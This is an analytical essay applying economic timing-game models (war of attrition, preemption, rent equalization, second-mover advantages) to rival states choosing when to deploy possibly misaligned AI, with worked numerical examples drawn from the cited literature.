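# Deploy first or wait: timing games between rival states when advanced AI may be misaligned

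## The choice between deploying first and waiting

A timing game is a model of a contest in which each player chooses when to act, and each player's reward depends on whether it acts before or after its rival. Economists have used such models since the 1970s to study patent races and firms' exit from declining industries. More recently, researchers have applied them and some closely related models to advanced artificial intelligence. In this setting, the act is deploying an AI system that may be misaligned, meaning that it may pursue goals its deployer did not intend and cause serious harm.

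Suppose two rival states each have an advanced AI system that may be misaligned, and each can deploy it now or wait. The state that deploys first may gain a lead in wealth or military power that the other never makes up. But it also takes the risk first, and if its system fails, the state that waited may escape the damage, share it, or learn from the failure. Karnofsky (2022) writes in *Racing through a minefield* that moving too fast may cause a catastrophe, while moving too slowly may let somebody less careful cause it.

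### What each side stands to gain and lose

Call the state that deploys first the first deployer and the other the follower. Deployment turns out safe with probability p, so the alignment risk is 1 − p. A safe system is worth V. The follower picks up a share S of that value, for instance by copying the system or trading with a richer neighbour, and the first deployer keeps the rest. An unsafe system does harm D to its deployer, and a fraction θ of that harm, somewhere between none and all, falls on the follower as well. Deploying costs I whatever happens. The expected payoffs of the first deployer (L) and the follower (F) are then:

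L = (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

F = SpV − θ(1 − p)D

The algebra comes from Tan (2025), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models two "sovereign agents" racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the cognitive work people do. Tan treats misalignment as a global event that harms both sides equally, which amounts to setting θ to 1, and expects S to be close to zero.

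As an invented example, let V be 100, D 150, I 5 and S one tenth, and let both sides suffer the full harm. If p is 0.7, the first deployer expects 63 in benefits, 45 in harm and 5 in costs, so L is 13. The follower expects 7 in benefits and the same 45 in harm, so F is −38.

Since S cannot fall below zero, a safe system in the rival's hands never leaves the follower worse off than before. This fits poorly with Tan's own account, in which the winner would in effect liquidate the loser's sovereignty. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) treats losing more convincingly. In its model of two states racing to use a risky technology, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e measures the enmity between them. A disaster gives each side −1, and if nobody ever wins or causes a disaster, each gets −q, with q smaller than e. A rival's victory is therefore worse than permanent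 stalemate, but still better than a disaster, because e is below 1. A government that sees its rival this way should set F lower than the formula does.

### Two comparisons

Suppose each state chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. If both deploy at the same moment, a coin toss settles whose system takes effect first. Stafford and colleagues likewise give evenly matched deployers an even chance of the first shot. Each cell below gives state A's payoff, then state B's.

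| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | F, L |
| **A deploys** | L, F | (L + F)/2, (L + F)/2 |

If B waits, A should deploy when L is greater than 0, the value of nobody deploying. If B deploys, A should deploy too when L is greater than F, because deploying then gives A the average of L and F, while waiting gives it F.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies in which no player could improve its payoff by changing only its own strategy. With the numbers above and fully shared harm, the type of equilibrium changes as p falls.

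At p = 0.9, L is 61 and F is −6. Each state deploys whatever the other does, and on average each comes out ahead. At p = 0.7, each still deploys whatever the other does, but the average of L and F is −12.5, so both would have been better off if both had waited. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.6, L drops to −11 and F to −54, and a state no longer wants to deploy unless it expects its rival to. There are now two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both deploy and expect to lose 32.5 each. The first is stable waiting, since neither state gains by deploying while the other waits. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which of the two the states will reach, which depends largely on what each believes about the other.

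Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same divide in a small model where two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from speed outweighs the shared loss, and a coordination problem when the loss is larger. Tan doubts that restraint can survive in the coordination case once a race is under way.

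In all these examples, L exceeds F. When L is also positive, each state hurries to avoid coming second, and the timing game is one of preemption. F can exceed L if the follower escapes the harm. With θ at 0 and p at 0.66, for example, L is 3.4 and F is 6.6. Each state then wants one of them to deploy but prefers that its rival do it, so the game is a war of attrition. If p falls to 0.6, F still exceeds L, but L is negative, so each state waits regardless of what it expects its rival to do.

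The table leaves out timing. In a timing game, a strategy specifies when a state will deploy if its rival has not, and what it will do if its rival has. Nash equilibrium does not require that a state would want to carry out the parts of its plan that never come into use, so an equilibrium can depend on an empty threat. Suppose B announces that it will answer any deployment by A by deploying an untested system of its own, which would be ruinous for both. A believes this and waits. B never has to carry out the threat, and neither side gains by changing its plan, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if A did deploy, B would do better to accept second place than to carry out its threat.

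Subgame perfection rules such plans out by requiring each player's plan to be its best one from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. In a game with a known end, an analyst can find plans that meet this requirement by backward induction, solving the last choice first and then working out what a player who foresees it would do one step earlier. Stafford and colleagues use a further restriction, Markov-perfect equilibrium, in which a player's plan depends only on where the race now stands, not on how it got there.

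### Three reasons to wait

A state may wait because its own safety research is still raising p. Tan writes the probability of a safe system as 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the speed of learning, so progress is quick at first and then slows. With λ at 0.5 a year, p reaches 0.7 after about two years and five months and 0.9 a little over two years later. In the running example, deploying first is worth 13 at the earlier date and 61 at the later one. A state with no rival would almost certainly wait for the 61. A state with a rival has to weigh the higher payoff against the chance that the rival deploys in the meantime, leaving the waiting state with −38. The zero in the table is therefore a lower bound on the value of waiting. It is the payoff if nobody ever deploys, and waiting is worth more if it keeps open the option of deploying something safer.

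Researchers model this improvement in different ways. Stafford and colleagues give each state three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance per period of reaching the next, with no risk of disaster at the highest level. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes a safety threshold that rises at a steady pace whatever the players do, with danger only when the more advanced player's capability exceeds it. Waiting then makes both sides safer, which is more hopeful than a model in which each side must do its own research.

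Another reason to wait is that a state may learn from its rival's experience. This information spillover is most valuable when the two systems are similar, because a failure in one is then strong evidence about the other. It raises F, because the follower can deploy later with a better estimate of p, or decide not to deploy at all. The formula for F above does not include this effect. Tan's game stops at the first deployment, and in the model of Stafford and colleagues each side's knowledge grows independently, so neither learns by watching the other. Abraham and colleagues call an advantage for the second mover "both plausible and significant" but leave it to future work. The models built specifically for states mostly omit one of the main reasons a cautious government might wait, so their predictions of racing should be discounted somewhat.

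Finally, the rival may bear the harm from its own deployment alone (θ = 0). This happens in the AI race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), where two companies choose in each round between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Each company's risk of failure at the end depends on how often it chose the unsafe option. A company that fails loses everything it earned, but its rival's payoff does not suffer. For states, this case is probably the exception. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, write that new technologies often combine private benefits with broadly distributed risks, which would put θ well above zero. Stafford and colleagues give the example of cyberweapons developed by the US government, which criminals stole and used, endangering Americans and people elsewhere. Whether a higher θ makes a state more or less willing to deploy is disputed.

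A government that says it is waiting until AI is safe could have any of these reasons in mind. If it is waiting for research to improve p, it has reason to hope that nobody deploys yet. But waiting for either of the other two reasons helps only if somebody deploys. If two states both wait for those reasons, each is waiting for the other to deploy, and a side that grows impatient, or comes to think its rival never will, may end the wait abruptly.

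### Harm that ends the game and harm that can be survived

In several of the models, a disaster is final. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), it permanently drives both firms' payoffs to zero, and their leading interpretation is the extinction of the industry. Their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has the same feature, and in the model of Stafford and colleagues a disaster ends the race. Nobody can learn from such a disaster because no decisions remain. The only news a follower can act on is that the rival deployed and both sides survived.

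If a failure is survivable, doing serious but limited damage, the follower gets a warning and the first deployer may get a second chance. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how a society should adopt a technology whose risks it can learn about over time, and find that it should adopt gradually, slowly at first and faster later. Their model has one society and no rival, but the case for going slowly depends on someone being around to use what early adopters learn. A minor accident might also set off a public backlash that stalls development and shrinks the first mover's advantage, an effect that Abraham and colleagues mention but leave out of their model.

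Whether a harm is terminal is separate from the value of θ. A terminal harm falls on both sides by definition, so θ is in effect 1, but θ can also be 1 when the harm is not terminal. For example, a financial panic that spreads from one state's failed system to the other's banks could hurt both states equally, and both could still learn a good deal from it. The argument that a shared risk gives the follower nothing to wait for is therefore much stronger when the harm is terminal than when it is only shared.

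### What counts as deploying, and why the players are usually firms

A state can deploy an AI system in several ways. It may use the system internally, for research or intelligence analysis, where no outsider sees it. It may also use the system militarily. Stafford and colleagues use the term "implementation" for any effort to build a form of the technology and use it for strategic advantage, such as mass-producing autonomous drone swarms to threaten a rival or attacking another power's financial institutions with a new cyberweapon. Finally, the state may allow the system's public release, which lets the rival examine it too and is likely to increase the spillover.

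War may lead to earlier military use of AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that parties to a conflict will field capable AI agents hastily and with less concern for their safety, especially where moving first gives an advantage. It also raises the possibility that commanders will instead avoid unpredictable systems, because a failure in battle can be devastating. There is little evidence yet for either tendency.

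What waiting achieves depends largely on whether the danger comes from developing AI or deploying it. When Fudenberg and Koh separate hidden internal capabilities from deployed ones in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the internal capabilities produce profit and risk only after a lag, when they are deployed. In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard comes from developing the technology, not from using it. If the second assumption is closer to the truth, a state that keeps building stronger systems still runs the risk, and withholding them from release protects nobody.

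Most of the formal models have firms as players, partly because they draw on earlier economic models of competition between firms, and partly because firms build the leading systems and profit is easy to express mathematically. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, builds on the economics of patent races from 1979 onwards, in which companies compete for a prize that goes to the first inventor. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also model firms racing to AGI, in work that UChicago Harris (2026) summarises. Besides Tan and Abraham and colleagues, the exceptions include Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), whose *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models states racing to implement a dangerous military technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) places the work of Stafford and colleagues between the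 patent race and the security dilemma of nuclear arms races.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest in footnotes that their results for firms might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they do not work this out. States differ from firms in two ways that seem likely to matter, one making restraint easier and the other making it harder. First, a firm in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* loses only its future profits in a disaster, and the paper notes that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society. A government presumably does count the deaths of its own citizens. Second, a firm that comes second still earns something, whereas a state may see its rival's success as a threat to its independence. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, greater enmity either raises the risk of disaster or has no effect on it.

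## 1974–1988: The war of attrition and the preemption game

The war of attrition comes from biology. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) asked how two animals settle a dispute, such as one over territory, without physical contact. Each displays at the other until one gives up and leaves. The winner gets a prize worth v, and both animals incur a loss that grows with the length of the contest. Each animal chooses only how long to continue.

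No fixed waiting time is stable. If every animal in a population stayed for exactly five minutes, a newcomer that stayed slightly longer would win every contest. If they all stayed so long that each lost more than half of v by waiting, each would come out behind on average, since each wins only half the time, and an animal that left at once would do better. Maynard Smith found that a random rule is stable, under which an animal still displaying has the same chance of leaving in the next moment however long the contest has lasted. If an animal loses one unit for each minute of display, that chance is 1/v per minute, so animals give up more slowly when the prize is larger. On average they gain nothing from the contest, because together they lose as much by waiting as the prize is worth.

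### The rate at which each state concedes

In the deployment game, conceding means deploying first, and the war of attrition arises when F exceeds L and L is positive. Waiting delays any benefit, which makes it worth less. A government that discounts the future at a rate r of 5 per cent a year values a benefit next year about 5 per cent less than the same benefit today.

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) solved a general version of this game in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*. They assume that a player always does better by following than by leading or moving at the same moment as the rival, and that the value of leading falls with time. Constant L and F fit these assumptions once a government discounts them.

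Suppose state A is deciding whether to deploy now or a very short time dt later. The delay costs it rL × dt. If B deploys at a rate of h per year, there is a chance of h × dt that B will deploy during the delay, in which case A gets F instead of L. A is indifferent between deploying and waiting when the expected gain equals the cost:

h(F − L) = rL, so h = rL/(F − L)

If B's rate were any higher, A would do better to keep waiting, and if it were any lower, A would deploy at once. The same reasoning with A and B swapped gives A's rate. In the general solution of Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, the numerator is how fast the value of leading falls, whatever the cause.

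For example, let L be 10, F 16 and r 5 per cent. Then h is 0.5/6, or about 8.3 per cent a year for each state. The combined rate of first deployment is about 16.7 per cent a year, so the expected wait is six years. The wait varies widely, with a 19 per cent chance that neither state has deployed after ten years.

Each state's expected payoff is 10, the same as if it had deployed on the first day. One state eventually gets 16 and the other 10, which averages 13, but delay reduces each state's payoff by 3 on average. In Maynard Smith's model, an animal's expected payoff is likewise the same as if it had left at once, which is zero.

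A larger reward for following lengthens the wait. If F is 30 instead of 16, each state's rate drops to 2.5 per cent and the expected wait grows to 20 years. A smaller reward for leading also lengthens the wait. In the previous section's example, with p at 0.66 and the follower escaping all the harm, L was 3.4 and F was 6.6. At the same discount rate, each state would deploy at a rate of about 5.3 per cent a year, and the expected wait would be just over nine years. As L approaches zero, so does the rate. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson show that it is an equilibrium for both players to wait to the end exactly when neither would get more by leading at the start than it gets if nobody ever moves. The same condition applies when each state chooses only once.

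It is more natural to read the rate as describing what a government's rival believes than to suppose that the government decides at random. B doesn't know the state of A's cabinet, budget or test results, so from B's point of view A might deploy at any time.

The result is harder to accept when the two states differ. B's rate has to keep A indifferent, so it depends on A's payoffs. Suppose A still gets 16 from following, but B would get 26. B then deploys at a rate of 8.3 per cent a year and A at only 3.1 per cent, so the state with more to gain from going second is almost three times as likely to go first. This is a strange prediction about governments, and a reason to treat the symmetric solution as a benchmark rather than a forecast.

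The war of attrition also depends on the assumption that L falls with time. If a state's safety research is raising p quickly, L rises, and the state has no reason to concede yet, however long its rival holds out. The model therefore fits two states whose research has mostly stopped raising p. Later papers changed other parts of the game. In *Racing to Ruin*, for example, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that each hope the other will stop developing AI first.

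### When one side gives way at once

The same game also has equilibria with no delay. Suppose B plans never to deploy first. A gets 10 if it deploys at once and nothing if it waits forever, so it deploys at once and B gets 16. Neither can gain by changing its plan. B's refusal is credible because, if A failed to deploy on the first day, the same two plans would still be best replies to each other on every later day. The equilibrium is therefore subgame-perfect. There is another equilibrium with the roles reversed, in which B deploys at once. There is also a range of equilibria in which one side deploys on the first day with some probability and, if it doesn't, both continue at the rates derived above.

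If one state gives way at once, the two get 26 between them, compared with 20 in the symmetric solution, but they need a way to decide which one gives way. Maynard Smith remarks that rational players would toss a coin, and he shows how animals could reach an equivalent arrangement. Suppose one animal arrived at the territory earlier, and both can tell which. A rule that the later arrival always retreats is stable, provided the earlier one is prepared to stay long enough to make a challenge unprofitable. This holds even if arriving early doesn't make an animal stronger. The opposite rule, that the earlier arrival retreats, is just as stable, and a population keeps whichever rule it happens to establish first.

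Two rival states would find this harder, because they play the game perhaps once and there is no population in which a rule could become established. They would have to borrow one from elsewhere. For instance, it might seem natural for the state that deployed the previous generation of systems first to go first again. But each state would prefer the rule that favours it, so they may well disagree about which applies.

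Announcements are unlikely to help. Maynard Smith points out that if animals settled contests by comparing stated intentions, every animal would claim it would stay forever. An animal that honestly signalled that it meant to leave soon would not benefit, because its opponent would outlast it. He cites a study of Siamese fighting fish in which contests varied widely in length and the eventual winner and loser behaved much alike until close to the end. A government's statement that it will never deploy first is similarly weak evidence, because a government that expected to give way next year would also have reason to say so.

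A deadline changes which outcomes are possible. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson consider games that end on a known date, when following still pays more than leading. They find that an equilibrium with random delay then requires the value of leading to fall to the value of the final outcome at exactly the same moment for both players, which they expect only when the players are alike. In their example of an oil company that loses its lease unless it drills by a certain date, leading is worth more than the final outcome right up to the deadline, so there is no random-delay equilibrium there either. So if two unlike states faced a fixed deadline, either one would deploy at the start or both would wait until the end.

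### Committing to a date in advance

When leading is better than following, each player fears going second instead of hoping to. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, studied two firms that learn of a new cost-cutting technology and must each decide when to adopt it. A firm that adopts first takes profits from its rival, but adoption gets cheaper over time, so each firm also has a reason to wait.

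In this model the firms fix their dates at the outset and keep to them whatever the other does. Reinganum found that two identical firms choose different dates. In a companion paper, *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (1981), she showed that this happens even though every firm has perfect information about the value of the technology, and that it persists as the number of firms grows without limit. The dates differ because adoption is worth less to a firm when others have already adopted. If one firm has chosen an early date, the other does best to choose a later one, when adopting costs less, although the firm that goes first earns more.

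Committing to a date protects the first firm's advantage. Although the first firm earns more, B doesn't choose a date just before A's, because A's date is fixed. If A is going to adopt on 1 June regardless, B would have to pay the high early price to adopt on 31 May and would get a lead of only one day.

It is hard to see how a state could make such a commitment. If a government planned to deploy in June and its rival deployed in May, the government would reconsider, and it might well wait until its own system was cheaper or safer. The rival would know this before it deployed.

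### Why the first move comes too early

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let each firm see and respond to what the other does. A firm that loses the race to be first then waits to adopt until the cost has fallen far enough. Adopting a day before its rival can therefore give a firm a lead of years, so each firm has a strong reason to move first.

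Suppose the value of deploying first in year t is L(t) = 20t − t², and the value of following is always 64. Both values are discounted to the start of the game.

| Year of first deployment | First deployer (L) | Follower (F) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 64 |
| 4 | 64 | 64 |
| 6 | 84 | 64 |
| 8 | 96 | 64 |
| 10 | 100 | 64 |

A state with no rival would deploy in year 10 and get 100. But if A plans to deploy in year 10, B can deploy slightly earlier and get almost 100 instead of 64. Expecting this, A would deploy even earlier. The same reasoning applies to every date when leading is worth more than following, back to year 4, when L first equals F. Before year 4, each state would rather follow, so neither deploys. In year 4 one of them deploys, and each gets 64.

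Economists call this kind of gain over a player's next best position a rent. The rent from leading is 36 in year 10 and zero in year 4. Fudenberg and Tirole call this result rent equalization because the threat of preemption drives the leader's payoff down to the follower's. Racing makes neither state better off, since the follower gets the 64 it would have had anyway and the 36 is lost. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that payoffs need not be equal when more than two firms compete, so the result may not carry over to a race among three or more powers.

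The same condition determines when a state deploys in the previous section's example, in which safety research raises p over time. If the harm falls only on the state that deploys, L and F are equal when p is about 0.67, a little over two years into the research. One state then deploys with roughly a one in three chance of disaster, and each state expects about 6.7, far less than the 61 from deploying first once p is 0.9. Tan applies the L = F condition to the harder case in which both states suffer the harm.

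A will deploy in year 4 only if it believes that hesitating would lose it the lead, since L is rising and a short delay would otherwise benefit it. So B must be ready to deploy immediately afterwards. But the two must not deploy together, because in this model simultaneous early adoption is the worst outcome for both. Fudenberg and Tirole reconciled these requirements by inventing a new kind of random strategy for continuous time. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) later confirmed their answer using a version in which firms can move only at fixed intervals. As the intervals shrink, the game's only symmetric equilibrium approaches theirs. Each firm goes first with probability one half, and the chance that both move at that date vanishes. Tsay (2012), in a comment on *Preemption and rent equalization in the adoption of new technology*, had shown that Fudenberg and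 Tirole's stated assumptions do not guarantee that the preemption equilibrium exists, so whether the result holds depends on the shape of the payoffs.

The states may collide by deploying at the same time if they start late. Suppose that a sudden advance gives both of them a deployable system in year 5, when L is already 75, and that deploying together would give each only 40. In Steg's formula, the chance that each firm adopts in any one short interval is (L − F)/(L − M), where M is the payoff from adopting together. Here that is 11/35, or about 31 per cent. The intervals follow one another almost instantly until at least one state moves, and the chance that both move at once is about 19 per cent. Each state still expects 64, because the risk of a collision exactly offsets the higher value of leading. An unexpected breakthrough in both countries is therefore more dangerous than slow progress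 towards the same point, even though the states' expected payoffs are no lower.

### Small doubts about the rival

The argument that leads back to year 4 depends on each side being certain that the other would move first if it could. *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* (Hendricks, 1992) relaxes that assumption. Each firm in the model thinks there is a small chance that its rival is an imitator, which can copy a technology but lacks the skills or equipment to introduce it. The longer its rival goes without moving, the more confident a firm becomes that it faces an imitator, which cannot move first. Even a capable firm therefore has a reason to wait, so that its rival will take it for an imitator. In equilibrium, the firms wait for a time after L first exceeds F, and then each begins to randomize when it moves.

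How long this delays the firms depends on how fast the two payoffs grow. Hendricks gives a formula for the case in which L and F both rise at steady rates between the preemption date and the best date for leading. If F rises three quarters as fast as L, a 10 per cent chance that the rival is an imitator keeps both firms waiting for at least 56 per cent of that period. If F doesn't rise at all, the same chance keeps them waiting for only 10 per cent of it. The effect is therefore large only when the follower's payoff rises almost as fast as the leader's.

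Some experimental evidence supports this. Hendricks cites work by McKelvey and Palfrey on the centipede game, in which two people take turns either claiming the larger share of a growing pot or passing. Standard theory predicts that the first player claims immediately, for the same reason that a state deploys in year 4. Only 37 of 662 games ended that way. The results fitted well with a model in which subjects allowed for a small chance that their opponent was an altruist who would never claim first. The players were not governments and had far less at stake, but the experiments suggest that full preemption requires more certainty about the other side than people usually have.

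Doubt about the technology itself can go further and make following the better position, as models from 1987 onwards show.

### When both can wait

Fudenberg and Tirole also showed that two firms can avoid the race even when they are certain about each other. If the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms can adopt late together in equilibrium. Among these models, this is the first formal condition for stable mutual waiting.

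As the cost of the technology falls, there comes a time when a firm's best response to its rival's adoption is to adopt immediately. From then on nobody can gain a lead, because the rival follows at once. L, F and the payoff from adopting together are then all the same. In Steg's restatement, the firms can wait for a date in this late period if adopting together then is worth at least as much to each as the best lead either could have taken earlier:

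best late joint payoff ≥ highest earlier value of L

Suppose in the example that the late period begins in year 12 and the best joint date is year 15. If deploying together in year 15 is worth 110 to each state, the states can wait, because the most either could get by breaking away is 100, in year 10. If deploying together is worth only 90, either state would do better to deploy around year 10. Each would then try to deploy before the other, which moves the first deployment back to year 4. A modest drop in the value of the late outcome, from 110 to 90, therefore brings the first deployment forward by eleven years.

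The condition makes waiting possible but does not guarantee it. With a joint payoff of 110, deploying in year 4 is still an equilibrium, because a state that expects its rival to race has to race as well. Hendricks reports that Fudenberg and Tirole gave several arguments for regarding the best joint date as the reasonable outcome. That may be right for firms in a familiar industry, but two hostile governments have less reason to expect each other to wait.

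Steg found further equilibria that Fudenberg and Tirole had missed. In these, both firms aim for a late joint date, but from some earlier point each believes the other may move at any moment, and this risk makes moving first exactly as good as waiting. Suppose that in the example the joint date is worth 100 to each state and the risk begins in year 6. Each state then deploys at a rate that starts at 40 per cent a year and falls to zero by year 10. The chance that both reach the joint date is about 31 per cent, and each state's expected value is 84. An outside observer who saw both states still waiting in year 8 could not tell whether they were in this equilibrium or the safe one.

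The outcome depends on how quickly each side sees and answers the other's move. A long delay before the follower responds makes an early lead more valuable, and Hendricks notes that joint adoption is more likely when the best response comes soon. Even a very short detection lag causes trouble as the agreed date for joint deployment approaches. If each state learns of its rival's deployment a month afterwards, a state can gain a month's unanswered lead by deploying a month before the agreed date. Its rival, expecting this, would deploy two months early, and the agreement unravels. Steg shows that when firms can move only at fixed intervals, late joint adoption is not an exact equilibrium, however short the intervals are. It survives only if firms ignore very small gains, which shrink toward zero as the intervals do. Good monitoring may therefore make the temptation to deploy early too small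 to matter, but it doesn't eliminate it.

Seeing the rival's move also doesn't help a state that has no effective response. In the previous section's example, the first deployer permanently keeps nine tenths of the value of a safe system. If the harm from a failure fell only on the state whose system took effect, and the two states agreed to deploy together once p reached 0.9, each would expect 35. A state that deployed the day before would expect 61, and its rival could do nothing to reduce that. Fudenberg and Tirole's firms can wait because a firm that falls behind can catch up by adopting the technology itself. If an early lead in AI is permanent, that reason for waiting doesn't apply, even if each state can see everything the other does.

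## 1987–2005: When the second mover does better

The follower in Fudenberg and Tirole's model gets the new technology later and more cheaply than the leader, but it can't copy the leader's work or learn from its experience. From 1987 onwards, economists built models in which the follower could do one or both. In many of these models, the race to be first became a war of attrition, which economists often call a waiting game.

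### Copying and licensing

Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, studied two firms competing to develop an innovation that the loser may then license or copy. If the loser benefits from its rival's discovery, the usual results about research races need not hold. They found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. Dasgupta (1988), in *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games*, compared races with waiting games.

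Suppose a technology that is certain to work is worth 24 to the state that deploys it first and 16 to the follower, and costs each of them 10. The leader's payoff, L, is then 14 and the follower's, F, is 6, so each state hurries to be first. If the follower can copy the technology for 1 instead of paying 10, F rises to 15, and each state would rather go second even though going first carries no risk. If the follower must also pay the leader a licence fee of 5, L rises to 19 and F falls to 10, so each state again prefers to go first.

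Firms can enforce a fee for copying through patent courts, but hostile states have nothing comparable, so free copying is probably the better model for them. How easily a rival could copy depends on what the first deployer reveals. Market conditions also matter. *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2019), a later paper that models firms developing new products, found that a war of attrition arises when demand is growing fast and is highly volatile.

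### Seeing the result before paying

A follower can also gain by finding out whether a technology works before buying it. Hoppe-Wewetzer (2000) added this information spillover to Fudenberg and Tirole's model in *Second-mover advantages in the strategic adoption of new technology under uncertainty*. She later summarised the model in a survey of the field, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (published as Hoppe, 2002).

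The technology is good with probability p, in which case it raises the profits of a firm that adopts it. Otherwise it is worthless. Both firms know p, and once one of them adopts, everyone learns whether the technology is good. The follower can therefore avoid paying for a worthless technology, a risk the first adopter has to take.

Take the same figures as before, without the cheap copying. The payoffs are:

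L = 24p − 10

F = p(16 − 10) = 6p

| p | First deployer (L) | Follower (F) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 2.4 | Neither state will go first |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | Each waits for the other |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 4.8 | Each rushes to be first |

L and F are equal when 18p = 10, so states switch from waiting to rushing at p ≈ 0.56. When p is below about 0.42, L is negative and neither state wants to lead.

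The spillover is the only reason to wait in this example. If the follower couldn't see the leader's result, it would have to decide based on p alone. At p = 0.5, it would expect to lose 2 by deploying second, so it would stay out and get nothing, while the leader would expect to get 2. At p = 0.8, it would expect to get 2.8 by deploying second, again less than the leader would. Without the spillover, leading beats following whenever leading has a positive expected payoff.

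If a good technology is worth a to the leader and b to the follower, costs c, and is worth the follower's while to buy, the switch comes at:

p = c/(a − b + c)

Anything that raises b makes the states wait at higher values of p, so copying and learning reinforce each other. For example, if the follower got 20 instead of 16, the states would wait until p reached about 0.71.

Hoppe's equilibrium has the same two cases. When p is above a critical value, the firms race as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model and get equal payoffs. Below that value, one firm adopts at the best date for a leader, the other follows if the technology turns out to be good, and the follower gets the higher payoff.

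Below the critical value, one firm accepts the worse role. If states could not agree on who should accept it, they might concede at random, as in the war of attrition. With L at 2, F at 3 and a discount rate of 5 per cent, each would deploy at a rate of 10 per cent a year, and the expected wait until the first deployment would be five years. Hoppe describes a model by Mariotti (1992) in which every firm always prefers another to go first and, in equilibrium, there is some chance that none ever adopts.

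The assumption that the first adoption reveals whether a technology works overstates what a follower would learn about AI. A firm that buys a new machine soon knows whether it cuts costs, but a misaligned AI system might behave well for months before causing harm. The follower's system might also fail in a way that the leader's did not. Either possibility makes following less valuable and narrows the range of conditions under which states wait.

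Some evidence from markets favors the second mover. Hoppe cites work by Golder and Tellis on 50 markets, in which late movers were more successful on average and almost half of the pioneers failed. Earlier studies had left out failed pioneers, which made going first look better than it was. But Hoppe also cites evidence that firms move early to preempt rivals. In the 1960s, American newspapers were less likely to adopt offset presses if their only local competitor had gone out of business.

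### When worse odds leave both sides better off

Hoppe's most surprising finding is that a small fall in p can raise both firms' payoffs by turning a race into a waiting game. She explains that the firms can lose more from racing than from the lower odds.

To see how this could happen, suppose that the payoffs above apply if the first deployment comes in the best year for a leader, and ignore discounting. Going first s years before that adds s²/2 to the leader's cost, because the technology is less mature. It also hurts the follower, which loses 1.8 for each extra year that its rival has a working technology and it doesn't. So:

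L = 24p − 10 − s²/2

F = p(6 − 1.8s)

At p = 0.56, L in the best year is 3.44 and F is 3.36. Each state would rather lead, so each tries to deploy before the other. The first deployment comes about two years early, and each state gets only about 1.25. At p = 0.55, L in the best year is 3.2 and F is 3.3. Neither state wants to deploy before the other, so one deploys in the best year, and both get more than twice what they get at p = 0.56, even though the odds are worse.

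At p = 0.56, however, the advantage of leading in the best year is only 0.08. A government is unlikely to start a race over so little, especially if it has any doubt about its rival's intentions. In practice, the change is likely to be more gradual. Still, a safety advance that raises p may well make both states worse off if it also sets off a race.

According to Hoppe, firms in such a race may each be worse off than if one of them could credibly promise not to preempt the other. Her comparison covers only the firms, and she writes that economists have given far too little attention to the effects on society. Early deployment might benefit customers even if it wasted the firms' profits, but it is less likely to benefit bystanders if the product is a dangerous AI system.

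### A general test

In Hoppe's model, whether players race or wait depends on how the leader's payoff, L, compares with the follower's payoff, F, at the leader's best date. In *Innovation timing games*, Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube (2005) developed an algorithm that extends the analysis to problems economists had been unable to solve. The algorithm allows the leader's payoff to rise and fall several times, but it requires that the follower's payoff never rise as the first move gets later (Smirnov and Wait, 2013, *Innovation in a generalized timing game*).

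Under that condition, comparing F and L at the leader's best date is enough to classify the game. If F is higher, then on every earlier date F was at least as high and L was no higher, so nobody has a reason to move early and the game is one of waiting. If L is higher, the game is one of preemption.

For rival states the condition may well fail, because a follower does better the longer its rival waits. It fails in the example where the follower loses 1.8 a year. At p = 0.55, following is better than leading in the leader's best year, but a year earlier L is 2.7 and F is only 2.3, so a state that expects its rival to move in that earlier year would rather move first. Racing is therefore a second equilibrium, alongside both states waiting until the best year. A state can be sure that its rival will wait only if following is better than leading at every date up to the leader's best one.

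Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube applied their method to two standard kinds of innovation. When firms are waiting for a cheaper way to make the same product, the second mover has the advantage whatever research costs. When they are waiting to launch a better product, the second mover has the advantage only if research is expensive. In her survey of their earlier work on new products, Hoppe explains that a contest that mainly takes time is a race, while one that mainly takes research spending favours the second mover. Developing advanced AI takes a great deal of both time and spending, so the result gives no clear prediction for it.

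### The value of the option to delay

A state can also learn about a technology without anybody deploying it, by testing its own system further or waiting to see how valuable the system will be. If deployment is hard to reverse, waiting for this information has a value of its own, which economists call the value of the option to delay. The term is an analogy to a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy something later at a fixed price.

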